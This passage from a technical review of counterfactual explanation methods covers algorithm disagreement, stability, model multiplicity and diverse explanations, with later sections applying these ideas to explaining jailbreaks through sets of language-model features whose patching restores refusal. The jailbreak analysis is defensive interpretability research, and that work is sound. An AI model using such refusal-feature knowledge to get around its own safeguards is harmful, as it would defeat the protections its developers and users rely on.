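Someone with all ten counterfactual algorithms could thus choose an explanation that omits almost any given attribute, and could choose one that includes a given attribute a little over 60% of the time. The exclusion figure matters to anyone worried about hidden discrimination, but it is weaker evidence of disagreement than it seems, because an attribute is unavoidable only if all ten algorithms change it. If each algorithm changed a random half of the attributes, all ten would change a given attribute about once in 1,024 times, so 99.9% of attributes could be excluded.

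Span is more informative, but it depends on how long the explanations are. NICE(spars) changed about 15% of the attributes on average, and GeCo changed about 74%. GeCo's average exceeds the average span of all ten algorithms together, which would be impossible if both averages covered the same cases. Presumably some algorithms often found no explanation, as CBR did for the woman above, and the average lengths omit those failures. If so, the failures also raise the exclusion figure, because an algorithm that returns nothing leaves out every attribute.

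Brughmans and colleagues looked for what drives the differences in span:

- **The dataset.** Average span ranged from about 20% on a chess dataset to 100% on several others. Their abstract names "data set characteristics" as a main driver, but the two they tested, the number of attributes and the model's accuracy, correlated only weakly with span (between −0.26 and 0.28). It is still unclear what makes some datasets worse than others.
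- **The type of algorithm.** The six algorithms that aim for plausibility had an average span of 57.5% with the random forest, against 37.4% for the four that aim only for proximity or sparsity. The plausibility algorithms tend to change more attributes, and there are more of them, so one would expect a higher span.
- **The model.** It made almost no difference whether they explained a random forest or a neural network. The spans for the two correlated at more than 99% across datasets. This means that explanations spread out by similar amounts, not that both models gave the same person the same explanation.

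### Algorithms that share an aim

Perhaps the algorithms disagree only because they have different aims, in which case those with the same aim should agree. To test this, Brughmans and colleagues measured the *feature disagreement* of one algorithm with another, which is the share of attributes in the first explanation that are missing from the second:

$$\text{feature disagreement}_{AB}=\frac{|E_A\setminus E_B|}{|E_A|}$$

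The measured difference between two explanations depends on which one you start from. Half of CFproto's changes for the woman above are missing from WIT's explanation, but only 29% of WIT's changes are missing from CFproto's.

For the random forest, the plausibility algorithms had an average feature disagreement of 39% with one another and 55% with the proximity and sparsity algorithms, as one would expect if the algorithms' aims mattered. But the proximity and sparsity algorithms disagreed *more* with one another (46%) than with the plausibility algorithms (36%). This is probably because a long explanation is likely to contain most of the attributes in a short one, regardless of the algorithms' aims.

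The appendix has a more balanced measure, Jaccard dissimilarity, which is the share of all attributes changed by either algorithm that only one of them changes. It is 0% if two algorithms change exactly the same attributes and 100% if they have none in common. Some pairs are especially revealing:

| Pair | Same aim? | Random forest | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| WIT and NICE(none) | Yes | 6.7% | 6.1% |
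| NICE(prox) and NICE(spars) | Yes | 18.8% | 12.2% |
| NICE(plaus) and NICE(prox) | No | 40.4% | 42.2% |
| CFproto and GeCo | Yes | 72.5% | 66.5% |
| DiCE and NICE(prox) | Yes | 74.7% | 78.6% |
| DiCE and SEDC | Yes | 83.2% | 86.4% |

The pairs of methods that agree most also search in similar ways. WIT and NICE(none) both return a real training record that is close to the person's and has the other prediction. NICE(prox) and NICE(spars) share an optimisation method. NICE(prox) agrees far more with NICE(plaus), a method from the same family with a different aim, than with DiCE, which has the same aim but searches differently.

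So different aims don't explain all the disagreement, and much of it seems to come from how the algorithms search. The comparison isn't quite clean, because one group with the "same aim" contains both algorithms that minimise distance and algorithms that minimise the number of changes. These criteria can pick different explanations even when both searches are perfect. Chance also plays some part. Brughmans and colleagues ran DiCE in a mode that samples at random, and with only one explanation per algorithm for each case, we can't tell how much DiCE's explanations vary between runs.

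### Evidence since 2024

In *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, Stefanowski (2026) concludes that no counterfactual method is clearly the best. New methods usually outperform older ones on selected measures, but the measures can conflict. Stefanowski also reports that even very similar methods produce counterfactuals that differ significantly in the values they change.

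In *Does Target Class Matter?*, Kareem, Bosman and colleagues studied image classifiers. A loan model has one alternative to refusal, but a handwritten-digit classifier has nine alternatives to "7", and each may need a different explanation. The researchers ran five methods on 100 images per model, for every possible target class, using datasets of digits and small colour photographs.

Success depended heavily on the choice of target. On the digits, the PIECE method reached the intended target only 27% of the time, although it reached at least one target for 79% of the images. It turned a 4 into a 9 in 57% of attempts, but a 7 into a 6 in only 9%. A researcher who tested one target per image could therefore get a good or bad result depending on the target.

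No method was best on every measure, and the measures of plausibility were only weakly correlated at best. Kareem and colleagues report rank correlations between pairs of these measures of −0.07 to 0.26, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Two algorithms designed to produce plausible explanations may therefore be optimizing for different things. However, the methods weren't always compared on the same trained network, because two of the five needed different software. In most cases the team trained a separate copy of each network for those two, and some pairs of copies differed in accuracy by around 5 percentage points.

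Neither paper repeats the 2024 measurements, so it is hard to say whether the standard algorithms for tabular data disagree more or less than they did then.

### Disagreements are not minimal explanations

None of these studies shows how many *minimal* explanations a decision has. The nine explanations of the woman's income change seven different sets of attributes, but some of these sets are not subset-minimal. Five of the explanations change capital gain, and three of those also change other attributes, even though raising capital gain to $8,614 is enough on its own.

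The remaining four explanations, from GeCo, SEDC, WIT and CFproto, don't change capital gain, so there must be at least one other subset-minimal set. All four do change her age. If some change of age would be enough by itself, then all nine explanations contain one of only two minimal sets, {capital gain} and {age}. But there could also be many more minimal sets. The published table doesn't show which is true, because it doesn't report the effect of undoing the changes one at a time.

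In their 2026 experiments, Ignatiev and colleagues measured how far common algorithms are from minimal. They computed one subset-minimal set for each prediction and compared its size with the number of attributes that three existing algorithms changed:

| Algorithm | Average changes, tree ensembles | Average changes, neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| DiCE | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| Growing Spheres | 3.5 | 9.8 |
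| A version of Wachter and colleagues' method | 20.6 | 20.1 |
| Subset-minimal sets | 2.0 | 1.9 to 2.1 |

This version of Wachter and colleagues' method minimises total distance rather than the number of attributes changed, and most of its changes are clearly not needed to flip the prediction. Two of its explanations may therefore differ mainly in their unnecessary changes. DiCE's explanations were much closer in size to the subset-minimal set, and were smaller than it for 13% of the tree predictions and 20% of the network predictions. This is possible because a subset-minimal set need not be the smallest.

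Comparing algorithms that each return one explanation can also undercount minimal explanations. For single decision trees, *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* gives exact counts of the subset-minimal sets of yes-or-no tests whose reversal flips a prediction. On the Adult dataset, the median was 201 sets per prediction and the maximum was 470. Across the 12 datasets for which the paper prints results, the lowest median was 13. The Adult trees used nearly 3,000 tests on average, such as whether someone is over 40, so many of the 201 sets may involve the same few attributes at different thresholds. But if even a tenth of the sets differed in substance, ten algorithms returning one explanation each could not find them all.

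## Whether an explanation survives small changes to the input or the model

Suppose an analyst has settled on one explanation out of several. A slightly different applicant, or next month's model, might still call for another. *Stability* is how little an explanation changes when the input, the model or the random seed changes slightly. In a survey of the field, Jiang, Leofante and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning*, separate several kinds of change that researchers often group together under "robustness". Three of them matter here:

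- *A changed input.* Two applicants with similar data should get similar counterfactuals. If applicants $x_1$ and $x_2$ get counterfactuals $c_1$ and $c_2$, the distance between $c_1$ and $c_2$ should be at most a fixed multiple of the distance between $x_1$ and $x_2$.
- *A retrained model.* An applicant who follows the advice should still get the loan if the bank has updated its model in the meantime. The usual measure is the percentage of counterfactuals that still work after retraining.
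- *An imperfectly executed change.* Small departures from the advice should not undo the approval. If an income of £55,000 would be enough but £55,100 would not, the applicant has good reason to doubt the explanation.

The test for a changed input compares two explanations. The other two tests only check whether a single explanation still works, which is a weaker requirement. An old counterfactual may still work on a retrained model even if a new search would return a different one. A counterfactual that still works is good enough for a loan applicant, but not for an engineer who wants to know why the new model fails.

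Virgolin and Fracaros (2023), in *On the robustness of sparse counterfactual explanations to adverse perturbations*, give the example of a heart patient whom a model classifies as high-risk. Treating a vitamin deficiency is the smallest change that would lower the classification, but normal fluctuations in the body could then push the patient back into the high-risk class. Treating blood pressure is a larger change that leaves more margin for such fluctuations. In their experiments on five datasets, disturbances of this kind often meant that the recommended change took much more effort than expected, and sometimes made it impossible. They also find that it is easier to guard against disturbances to the attributes an explanation changes than to those it leaves alone.

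### Unique but unstable, or tied but stable

Neither stability nor uniqueness implies the other, though the two are easy to confuse. Suppose a bank adds an applicant's income points to their savings points and approves anyone whose total reaches 10. An applicant with 3 income points and 4 savings points needs 3 more, split in any way between income and savings. If we measure a change by the total points added, infinitely many counterfactuals are therefore equally minimal. But the bank's advice is still stable if it always recommends adding only income points. If the same applicant had 4.1 savings points, the bank would recommend adding 2.9 income points instead of 3.

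*Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) gives an example of the opposite case, an automated check that accepts a profile picture if the person is either much lighter or much darker than the background. Let $x$ be the person's brightness minus the background's, on a scale where the check accepts $x\le-1$ and $x\ge1$. A picture at $x=0.01$ has exactly one nearest counterfactual, at $+1$, and a picture at $x=-0.01$ has exactly one, at $-1$. The pictures are almost identical and both explanations are unique, but the first user should darken the background and the second should lighten it.

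### Why no method can always avoid the jump

Fokkema and colleagues prove that this problem is not limited to one method. Their theorem covers *attribution methods*, which give each input $x$ a vector $\varphi(x)$ with one weight per attribute. A counterfactual $c$ fits this description, with $\varphi(x)=c-x$. They consider two properties.

A method is *recourse sensitive* if it points towards available recourse. Suppose a user can move a distance of at most $\delta$. Whenever there is an acceptable input within that distance, the method has to satisfy

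$$\varphi(x)=\alpha\,(y-x)\quad\text{for some }\alpha>0\text{ and some acceptable }y\text{ with }\lVert y-x\rVert\le\delta$$

The length of the vector doesn't matter, and if several directions work, the method may choose any of them. If no acceptable input can be reached, the method may return anything.

A method is *continuous* if its explanation $\varphi(x)$ never jumps as $x$ changes gradually. This is a weak form of stability, since the explanation can still change quickly.

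The picture check shows why the two can conflict. Let the permitted step be $\delta=1$, and suppose that some method has both properties.

1. If $0<x<1$, raising $x$ by 1 gets the picture accepted, while lowering it by up to 1 does not. So $\varphi(x)$ must be positive.
2. If $-1<x<0$, the reverse is true, so $\varphi(x)$ must be negative.
3. At $x=0$, both $-1$ and $+1$ are exactly one step away. Recourse is available, so $\varphi(0)$ must point one way or the other and cannot be zero.
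4. By continuity, $\varphi(0)$ is the limit of the positive values on its right, so it can't be negative. It is also the limit of the negative values on its left, so it can't be positive. It must therefore be zero, which contradicts step 3.

The contradiction exists for every step size from 1 up to, but not including, 2. With a step smaller than 1, a user at $x=0$ has no recourse, so the method may return zero there and the contradiction disappears. With a step of 2 or more, a method could recommend that every user raise $x$. This would be stable, but a user at $-0.9$ would have to move by 1.9 even though moving 0.1 the other way would be enough.

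The general theorem is that for any permitted step, there is some continuous model for which no attribution method has both properties. Apart from trivial cases, such as a user who can never be satisfied, it holds for many definitions of what the user wants, as long as satisfaction depends only on the model's old and new outputs. The theorem doesn't imply that every model has this problem, but the picture check involves nothing more complicated than squaring $x$, and Fokkema and colleagues expect problematic inputs in most non-trivial models, including decision trees and neural networks.

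They also tried several popular attribution methods on pictures. For a rejected picture with no contrast, most gave every pixel a weight of zero. One version of LIME gave every pixel the same large positive weight, even though brightening the whole picture leaves the contrast unchanged.

### The jump happens at a tie

The nearest counterfactual is always recourse sensitive, so in the picture check it can't also be continuous. It jumps at $x=0$, where $-1$ and $+1$ are equally near. Fokkema and colleagues show that, under weak conditions, the nearest counterfactual can jump only at inputs where it isn't unique. But a tie doesn't always cause a jump, since the example of the bank that adds income and savings has ties everywhere and no jumps.

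In two dimensions, they consider a model that accepts every point on or outside a circle of radius 1. Every point inside has a unique nearest counterfactual, directly outwards, except the centre, which is equally far from every point on the circle. Two applicants on opposite sides of the centre, each 0.01 away from it, are 0.02 apart, but their nearest counterfactuals are 2 apart, a hundred times as far.

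With continuous data and ordinary distance, the inputs with such ties have zero volume. But anyone close to a tie has a near neighbour who gets very different advice, and in extreme cases this could be true of every applicant. Ties are also much more common when minimality is measured by the number of changes, as it was in Ignatiev and colleagues' experiments on tree ensembles.

Fokkema and colleagues discuss several ways out:

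- **Restrict the model.** If the acceptable inputs form a convex region, meaning that a straight line between any two of them never leaves it, the nearest counterfactual is always unique and never jumps. Linear classifiers qualify, but adding one squared term can be enough to bring the problem back.
- **Use more abstract attributes.** The picture check is linear in the squared contrast $x^2$, so it could tell every user to "increase the contrast". This is stable, but leaves the user to work out whether to lighten or darken the background.
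- **Return a set.** The method could list every direction that works. With a step of 1.2, users between $-0.2$ and $0.2$ would get both options, and any two users less than 0.4 apart would have at least one option in common. With a step of exactly 1, the overlap shrinks to a single point and the list helps very little.

*Promoting Counterfactual Robustness through Diversity* (2023) develops the idea of returning a set of counterfactuals. According to the survey by Jiang and colleagues, such sets can, under some assumptions, satisfy a relaxed form of stability in which similar inputs are guaranteed to get sets that contain similar counterfactuals.

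### Equally good models

A bank that retrains its model may get one that is just as accurate but makes different decisions about some applicants. *Predictive multiplicity* means that equally good models make conflicting predictions for the same input. It involves several models, whereas even a single model can have multiple explanations for one prediction.

The collection of equally good models is called the *Rashomon set*, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. A common definition is

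$$\mathcal R(\varepsilon)=\{\theta:\ L(\theta)\le L(\hat\theta)+\varepsilon\}$$

where $\hat\theta$ is the best model's weights, $L$ is its training loss and $\varepsilon$ is a small tolerance. In a review of 80 papers, Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025), in *Systemizing Multiplicity*, argue that loss alone is too narrow a test, because developers also choose models for other qualities. Which model a developer ends up with can depend on something as arbitrary as a random seed.

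Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2020), in *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity*, tested how well two types of counterfactual transfer between models with similar error rates. The type they call "sparse" is the nearest input that gets approval, even if it changes many attributes slightly. The other type, data-supported counterfactuals, must also resemble real data. They generated both types on two credit datasets using one model, then tried them on other models, including models of a different kind. The data-supported counterfactuals transferred better in almost every comparison. The main exception was a transfer from random forests to linear models on one dataset.

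For example, one refused applicant had made three payments 30–59 days late, none 60–89 days late and four over 90 days late. Ustun and colleagues' method recommended reducing the 30–59-day count from three to two but increasing the 60–89-day count from zero to two. A nearest-neighbour search recommended tiny changes to almost everything, including having −0.13 real estate loans. The data-supported method recommended having no late payments at all. The first two recommendations move the applicant just across one model's boundary, and another model's boundary may be somewhere else. The third makes the applicant resemble people who repay their loans, and most good models will classify those people the same way.

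Data-supported counterfactuals are safer in this way, but they can't be closer than the nearest counterfactual of any kind, and on both datasets they required larger changes. Pawelczyk and colleagues also give a bound under which these changes are less than twice as large, assuming a perfect model of the data. This bound can't hold for every dataset. If all real applicants lie along a line and the approval boundary runs almost parallel to it, the nearest realistic counterfactual may be many times further away than the nearest unrealistic one.

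Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026), in *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, give a more general reason for the pattern. They prove that, for models flexible enough to fit any labelling of the training data, a randomly chosen good model is more likely to approve an input the more positive examples dominate at that point. Advice that survives retraining therefore has to recommend changes that move people into regions where approvals clearly outnumber refusals.

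### Making advice survive a new model

One approach is to use several models at once. A bank with ten equally good models, each with its own prediction and counterfactual, could accept the majority prediction and offer only counterfactuals that work on every model in that majority. Jiang, Leofante and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Recourse under Model Multiplicity via Argumentative Ensembling*, on three datasets with sets of 10, 20 and 30 neural networks. On average, a counterfactual from one model worked on only 53.0% to 75.7% of the models that agreed with it about the original prediction. For 34% to 70% of inputs, no counterfactual worked on all the models that agreed.

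Their alternative treats models and counterfactuals as arguments in a debate. Two models conflict if they make different predictions, and a model conflicts with any counterfactual that doesn't work on it. Each model supports its own counterfactual. The algorithm then looks for the largest group that has no internal conflicts and can answer every attack from outside, taking into account any preferences, such as for more accurate models. The group always contains at least one model and one counterfactual, and every counterfactual in it works on every model in it.

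However, the group need not represent the majority. In the paper's worked example, three models reject an applicant and two accept. No counterfactual works on all three rejecting models, but one works on both accepting models, so the algorithm accepts the applicant. Such reversals were uncommon in the experiments, where the basic version matched the majority for 94.3% to 99.4% of inputs. But it kept only 31% to 58% of the models, compared with 81% to 98% for a majority vote. The counterfactuals work on all the remaining models because the algorithm has dropped the ones on which they fail, so their success isn't evidence that they would work on any equally good model.

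Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova (2026), in *ElliCE*, take the whole Rashomon set as their target, or at least an approximation to it. Near the best model, the set is roughly an ellipsoid: long in directions where changing the weights barely affects the loss, and short where it affects the loss a lot. For a linear model, ElliCE finds the nearest input $c$ that even the least favourable model in the ellipsoid would approve:

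$$\min_c\ \lVert c-x\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat\theta^{\top}c-\sqrt{2\varepsilon\,c^{\top}H^{-1}c}\ \ge\ t$$

Here $\hat\theta^{\top}c$ is the current model's score, $t$ is the score needed for approval, and the matrix $H$ describes how sharply the loss curves. The square root is the most that any model in the ellipsoid could lower the score.

Turbal and colleagues prove that the solution works for every model in the ellipsoid, that it is unique, and that the counterfactual never moves farther than the applicant does. This is consistent with the impossibility theorem because the inputs that all these linear models approve form a convex region. The solution is unique because this region is convex and distance is measured in the ordinary way, so it would also be unique for a single linear model. Uniqueness isn't guaranteed when distance is measured by counting changes, as it is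 with patches.

For neural networks, only the first guarantee carries over fully to the original inputs. The other two hold for the network's internal representation just before its final layer, but not necessarily for inputs such as income and debt. The ellipsoid also covers only models close to the current one.

In tests on a diabetes dataset with small neural networks, ElliCE did better than three rival methods. The table gives the percentage of counterfactuals that worked on *every* model in a test collection, and how far they were from the original input:

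| Method | Retrained models | Distance | Models with perturbed weights | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ElliCE | 98% | 2.15 | 98% | 3.22 |
| T:Rex | 94% | 2.47 | 94% | 4.18 |
| ROAR | 86% | 1.86 | 31% | 1.86 |
| PROPLACE | 48% | 2.01 | 8% | 2.01 |

ElliCE's counterfactuals were further from the original inputs than those of ROAR and PROPLACE, which may account for part of its advantage, but T:Rex's were even further away and did slightly worse. On German credit data, a method that bounds the changes in a model's weights did about as well as ElliCE at a similar distance, though it took about 98 times as long.

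Turbal and colleagues also prove that, in the linear case, protecting against a larger Rashomon set always increases the distance to the counterfactual. The relationship is less clear for more complex models, and the survey by Jiang and colleagues mentions experiments in which robust methods found closer counterfactuals than ordinary methods did.

Distance is not the only cost. In 7,020 runs on 39 datasets, Ganesh and colleagues found that the regions where advice is safest tend to reflect the behaviour of the majority. More robust advice generally widened the gap between groups in the burden of recourse. They propose that the bank share the work by training $k$ models and deploying one that honours its earlier advice. If a random good model would approve an applicant with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $k$ independent models does is

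$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With $p=0.5$ and three models, the formula gives 87.5%. It applies to one applicant at a time, but a bank has to use the same model for everyone, and a model that suits one applicant may not suit another. In the experiments, choosing the best of 10 or 100 models for the whole population still helped, mostly where the advice already worked for a moderate share of people.

### What might carry over to an updated language model

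These experiments on changed models used tabular data and fairly simple models, so we can only infer what they imply for a language model that its developer updates every few weeks.

Minimal explanations probably have little margin for change. In the invented five-patch example, each of the four subset-minimal flipping sets supplies exactly the 3 points needed for refusal. If an update raised the requirement to 3.5, all four would fail. The new subset-minimal sets would be the seven pairs that include A or B, and {C, D, E}. One of those pairs, {A, B}, already worked before the update but did not meet any grade of minimality. Applying a patch imperfectly could also make a set fail, since patch A at 90% strength would supply only 2.7 points. Real flipping sets may have more slack, because patches come in whole units and can overshoot. But a search that removes every unnecessary patch also removes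 whatever margin those patches provided.

Small flipping sets may resemble the nearest counterfactuals that transferred badly between credit models in Pawelczyk and colleagues' study. Each patched value comes from a real run of the model, but combining a few patched features with thousands of unpatched ones may produce a state that the model never reaches by itself. If so, larger sets that bring the activations closer to those of an ordinary refusal should survive updates better. One could test this by applying old flipping sets of different sizes to the new version of a model.

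The impossibility theorem is harder to apply here because it concerns inputs that vary continuously, whereas prompts change by whole tokens. It could apply to a method that computes a steering vector from activations, which vary continuously, but it wouldn't show that any particular language model has the problem. A flipping set is a list of features, so it can only stay the same or change abruptly. It would be more useful to measure how often rewording the jailbreak changes the set, and how much the old and new sets overlap.

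Explanations are harder to compare before and after an update for a language model than for a loan model, because the updated language model may need a new sparse autoencoder, whose features might not match the old ones. If the explanation changes, the cause could be the model, the autoencoder, or an arbitrary choice between tied flipping sets. An analyst would first need to know how much the explanation varies when the model hasn't changed.

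*Flexible and Robust Counterfactual Explanations with Minimal Satisfiable Perturbations* considers counterfactuals in general and says that whether an explanation should stay the same depends on the application. A loan applicant who has spent a year following the bank's advice needs that advice to remain valid. But if an update changes how a language model computes refusal, as a different training method did in Nguyen and colleagues' comparison, an engineer needs the explanation to change too.

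## Giving several different explanations instead of one

When one decision has several good explanations, an obvious response is to return more than one. Wachter and colleagues already recommended this for many situations. The hard part is getting explanations that really differ, since a search run ten times may find the same answer each time.

### How DiCE builds a varied set

Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, tackle this with DiCE, one of the ten algorithms that Brughmans and colleagues later compared. DiCE searches for all $k$ counterfactuals at once. Given a model $f$, a person's data $x$ and the desired output $y$, it solves

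$$\min_{c_1,\dots,c_k}\ \frac1k\sum_{i}\text{loss}\big(f(c_i),y\big)+\frac{\lambda_1}{k}\sum_{i}d(c_i,x)-\lambda_2\det K$$

The first term is for validity, meaning each counterfactual has to flip the prediction. A squared penalty can keep pulling the output towards its target after the flip, which makes the changes larger than necessary. DiCE's penalty instead falls to zero once the model gives the desired outcome a probability of about 73%. The second term is for proximity, the counterfactuals' average distance from the original input.

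The third term rewards diversity. $K$ is a matrix of similarities between the counterfactuals, with $K_{ij}=1/(1+d(c_i,c_j))$. For two counterfactuals at a distance $d$ from each other,

$$\det K=\det\begin{pmatrix}1&\frac{1}{1+d}\\[2pt]\frac{1}{1+d}&1\end{pmatrix}=1-\frac{1}{(1+d)^2}$$

Two identical explanations score 0, two at a distance of 1 score 3/4, and two at a distance of 3 score 15/16. The score never reaches 1, so most of the possible gain comes from the first unit of separation. Mothilal and colleagues use $\lambda_1=0.5$ and $\lambda_2=1$. Suppose two explanations start identical and one moves directly away from the applicant. Each unit of distance adds 0.25 to the penalty, and once the two are more than 1 apart, the penalty grows faster than the score.

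If two of three explanations are identical, the determinant is 0 no matter how different the third is. The average distance between the three would still be positive, so the duplicate could go unnoticed.

Mothilal and colleagues tested DiCE on 500 cases from each of four datasets. DiCE found almost as many distinct, valid counterfactuals as they asked for, up to ten per case. The next best method restarts an ordinary search from random points, and on data about bail applicants, most of its ten results were duplicates or did not flip the prediction. DiCE's counterfactuals were generally further from the original input.

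One of the bail applicants was an African-American woman over 45 with ten prior offences and a felony charge. The model predicted that she would reoffend. DiCE returned four ways to flip this:

- she is Caucasian;
- she has no prior offences and is a man;
- she has no prior offences and is Hispanic;
- she has nine prior offences and the charge is a misdemeanour.

The first shows that changing her race is enough on its own. Someone who saw only the last would have no reason to suspect this.

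It is less clear that diversity helps people predict what a model will do. Mothilal and colleagues used a very simple classifier as a stand-in for a user. They trained it on the original input and its counterfactuals, then checked how well it matched the real model on similar inputs. It often did better than LIME, which fits a linear model around the input. But on most of the datasets, counterfactuals generated without the diversity term worked about as well.

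### Different in what respect?

DiCE measures diversity by distance, which isn't always the difference that matters. *Achieving Diversity in Counterfactual Explanations* separates three kinds. Explanations can differ in *criteria*, with each striking its own balance between goals such as closeness and plausibility. They can differ in the *feature space*, either in the values they recommend or in which attributes they change. Or they can differ in the *actions* they require. A pair can do well on one measure and badly on another:

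| Pair of explanations | Recommended values | Attributes changed | Actions required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earn £45,000, or earn £75,000 | Far apart | Same | Same |
| Owe £1,000 less, or use 20% less of a £5,000 credit limit | Close | Different | Same |
| Lighten a picture's background, or darken it | Far apart | Same | Opposite |

In the second row, paying off £1,000 does both things at once.

The review classifies 33 methods, 24 of which aim for different feature values. According to the review, this probably does little for applicants, except as a rough substitute for different actions, though it may help developers debug a model. The review also warns that many methods, including DiCE, produce redundant explanations when users request more.

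Something similar could happen with jailbreaks. Two flipping sets might contain different features whose directions are nearly the same, so the sets would have almost the same effect.

### Pooling several explainers

Running several algorithms and pooling their results can also produce varied explanations. *Ensemble of Counterfactual Explainers* (Guidotti and Ruggieri, 2023) gives each algorithm a random sample of known cases and a random subset of the attributes it may change. An algorithm that can't change the most influential attribute has to find a counterfactual that changes others. The method then selects a few counterfactuals that are close to the original input but together have many different neighbours in the pool.

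In *A multi-criteria approach for selecting an explanation from the set of counterfactuals*, Stępka, Lango and Stefanowski (2024) pooled explanations from nine algorithms but returned only one. They worry about choice overload, the finding that people choose less well from a long list than from a short one. For one person in the Adult income dataset, the nine algorithms produced 82 candidates. They removed five that didn't flip the prediction and 18 that changed race, sex or native country, which left 59. They scored these on closeness to the person, closeness to real records, and how often the model gives the desired outcome to similar people. They dropped every candidate for which another was better on at least one score and no worse on the others. From the remaining 13, they picked the one nearest to an imaginary candidate with the best score on all three. The chosen explanation changed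 only capital gain, from $0 to $17,327.

This makes sense for recourse, but much less for an investigation. Of the 18 counterfactuals they removed because nobody could act on them, 17 changed the person's race, and an investigator looking for discrimination would want to see those. A counterfactual that scores worse than another is also still true of the model.

The last step raises the problem of choosing a distance measure again. On German credit data, Stępka and colleagues measured distance from the imaginary candidate with three standard formulas, and the selected counterfactuals changed an average of 6.1, 5.0 or 4.4 attributes, depending on the formula. Stefanowski suggests that users could look at all the remaining candidates if there are few enough.

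### The case that multiplicity is not a defect

One decision can have many counterfactual explanations, which some critics consider a disadvantage. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, reply that this is "not necessarily problematic". Each of their explanations is a set of attributes that flips the decision when all of them are moved to fixed replacement values, such as their averages, and no proper subset does the same. Each explanation is true, and users can choose among them according to a stated preference.

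They also argue that a single summary loses information. Using real peer-to-peer loans, they simulated a lender that rejects anyone with a predicted default risk above 23%. For two rejected applicants, SHAP ranked the same attributes as most important. But one had six counterfactual explanations and the other had 15, and the only one they shared was that the loan was too large.

To favor some explanations over others, they assign a penalty to changing each attribute and search first for changes that move the score most per unit of penalty. They tried this on a simulated advertising campaign that targeted people by their Facebook Likes. For one user, the first explanation was two obscure pages. When they lowered the penalty for popular pages, the first explanation was four different pages, including Pink Floyd and *American Idol*.

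For someone seeking recourse, I would expect little disagreement with the conclusion, but the premises need some qualification.

Whether an explanation is true depends on the replacement values. When Fernández-Loría and colleagues used the value they would expect for similar approved applicants instead of the average, the lists of six and 15 explanations each shrank to a single explanation, that income was too low.

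The six explanations also offer fewer than six options. Two of them differ only in whether they include the upper or the lower end of the applicant's credit score range. Another combines a higher income with a smaller monthly instalment, but every loan in the data had the same interest rate and duration, so only a smaller loan would reduce the instalment. An explanation can also be true of the model but describe a change that is impossible in practice. Over a third of the DiCE counterfactuals that changed someone's education on the income data were infeasible, mostly because they added a degree without increasing the person's age.

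Still, an applicant needs only one route that works, so with these qualifications the argument succeeds for recourse.

The premise that each explanation is true holds up well for an engineer diagnosing a jailbreak. In the five-patch example, {A} and {B} each restore refusal, so the jailbreak depended on both features. The two explanations conflict only if someone presents one as the whole reason. If anything, this is a reason to find more explanations, because an engineer who sees only {A} doesn't know about B.

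The premise about preferences does worse. An applicant's preferences reflect what the applicant can do. An engineer who prefers features with clear labels will get explanations with clear labels, whether or not those features account for most of the failure. (A preference between possible repairs, such as for the one with the fewest side effects, would be more reasonable.)

The argument also assumes that it doesn't matter much which explanations are missing. That may be true for an applicant who has one workable route, but an engineer may want to know whether a feature appears in every explanation or in none.

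### A varied sample is not a complete list

A sample can show that a feature matters, as the bail example did for race, but not that the feature is in every explanation or in none. Suppose a search over the five patches returned {A} and {C, D}. These share no patches, so the sample looks as varied as possible, but it omits B, which restores refusal by itself. A sample of {C, D} and {C, E} would wrongly suggest that every explanation needs C.

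For example, Fernández-Loría and colleagues explained why a simulated charity campaign would write to a particular household. All six explanations they list include the household's average gift and its most recent gift. But their published algorithm examines only 30 combinations of attributes by default, and the 26 attributes form 325 pairs, plus larger combinations. There may well be a seventh explanation that leaves out the average gift.

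If adding patches never undoes a refusal, the hitting-set duality offers a way to finish the list. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* notes that researchers use it to enumerate explanations. For a jailbreak, one version would go as follows:

1. Choose some features to leave alone, including at least one from every flipping set found so far, and patch all the others.
2. If refusal returns, remove unnecessary patches until a new subset-minimal flipping set remains.
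3. If it doesn't, the features left alone protect the jailbreak. Record them, and never again choose a group that contains all of them.
4. Stop when there is no group left to choose.

On the five patches, the search might first find {A}, {B} and {C, D}. Leaving A, B and C alone then fails to restore refusal, but leaving only A, B and D alone restores it and reveals {C, E}. Leaving A, B, D and E alone fails again, and no other choice remains, so there are exactly four flipping sets. The drawback is that there may be many sets to find. With the twelve interchangeable features, the search would have to find all 924.

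Sometimes it is enough to prove that a feature occurs in some explanation, or in all of them, without listing every explanation. In *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations*, Huang, Cooper and colleagues (2022) give algorithms for deciding both questions for two classes of model and show that the problems are hard for others. If patches are monotonic, we can test whether a feature is in every flipping set by patching all the other features and checking whether the model still complies.

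The claim also depends on which kind of explanation it is about. *ExplAIner* (2026) calls a feature necessary if it is in every *abductive* explanation, the kind that guarantees the current output. In its example, the abductive explanations are $\{x_1,x_2\}$ and $\{x_1,x_3,x_4\}$, so $x_1$ is necessary. By the duality, changing $x_1$ alone can flip the output. A and B are necessary in this sense because both protecting sets contain them, but A and B each belong to only one of the four flipping sets.

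Scores that average over explanations also need a complete list. *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (2026) describes *formal feature attribution*, which scores each feature by the share of all abductive explanations that contain it. For the five patches, C, D and E each score 1/2. If the search had stopped after finding {A, B, C}, C would have scored 1, and D and E would have scored 0.

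### What jailbreak explainers return

No published method for explaining jailbreaks appears to return either a diverse selection of flipping sets or a complete list of them. LOCA returns one sequence of patches. Kumar and Ahuja describe an earlier method by Yeo and colleagues (2025), which shortlists features whose directions resemble the model's refusal direction and keeps those that most affect the output when patched. *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (2026) scores features individually, partly by how strongly they are suppressed, so it can find safety features that should have been active but weren't. Both methods rank individual features rather than returning alternative sets.

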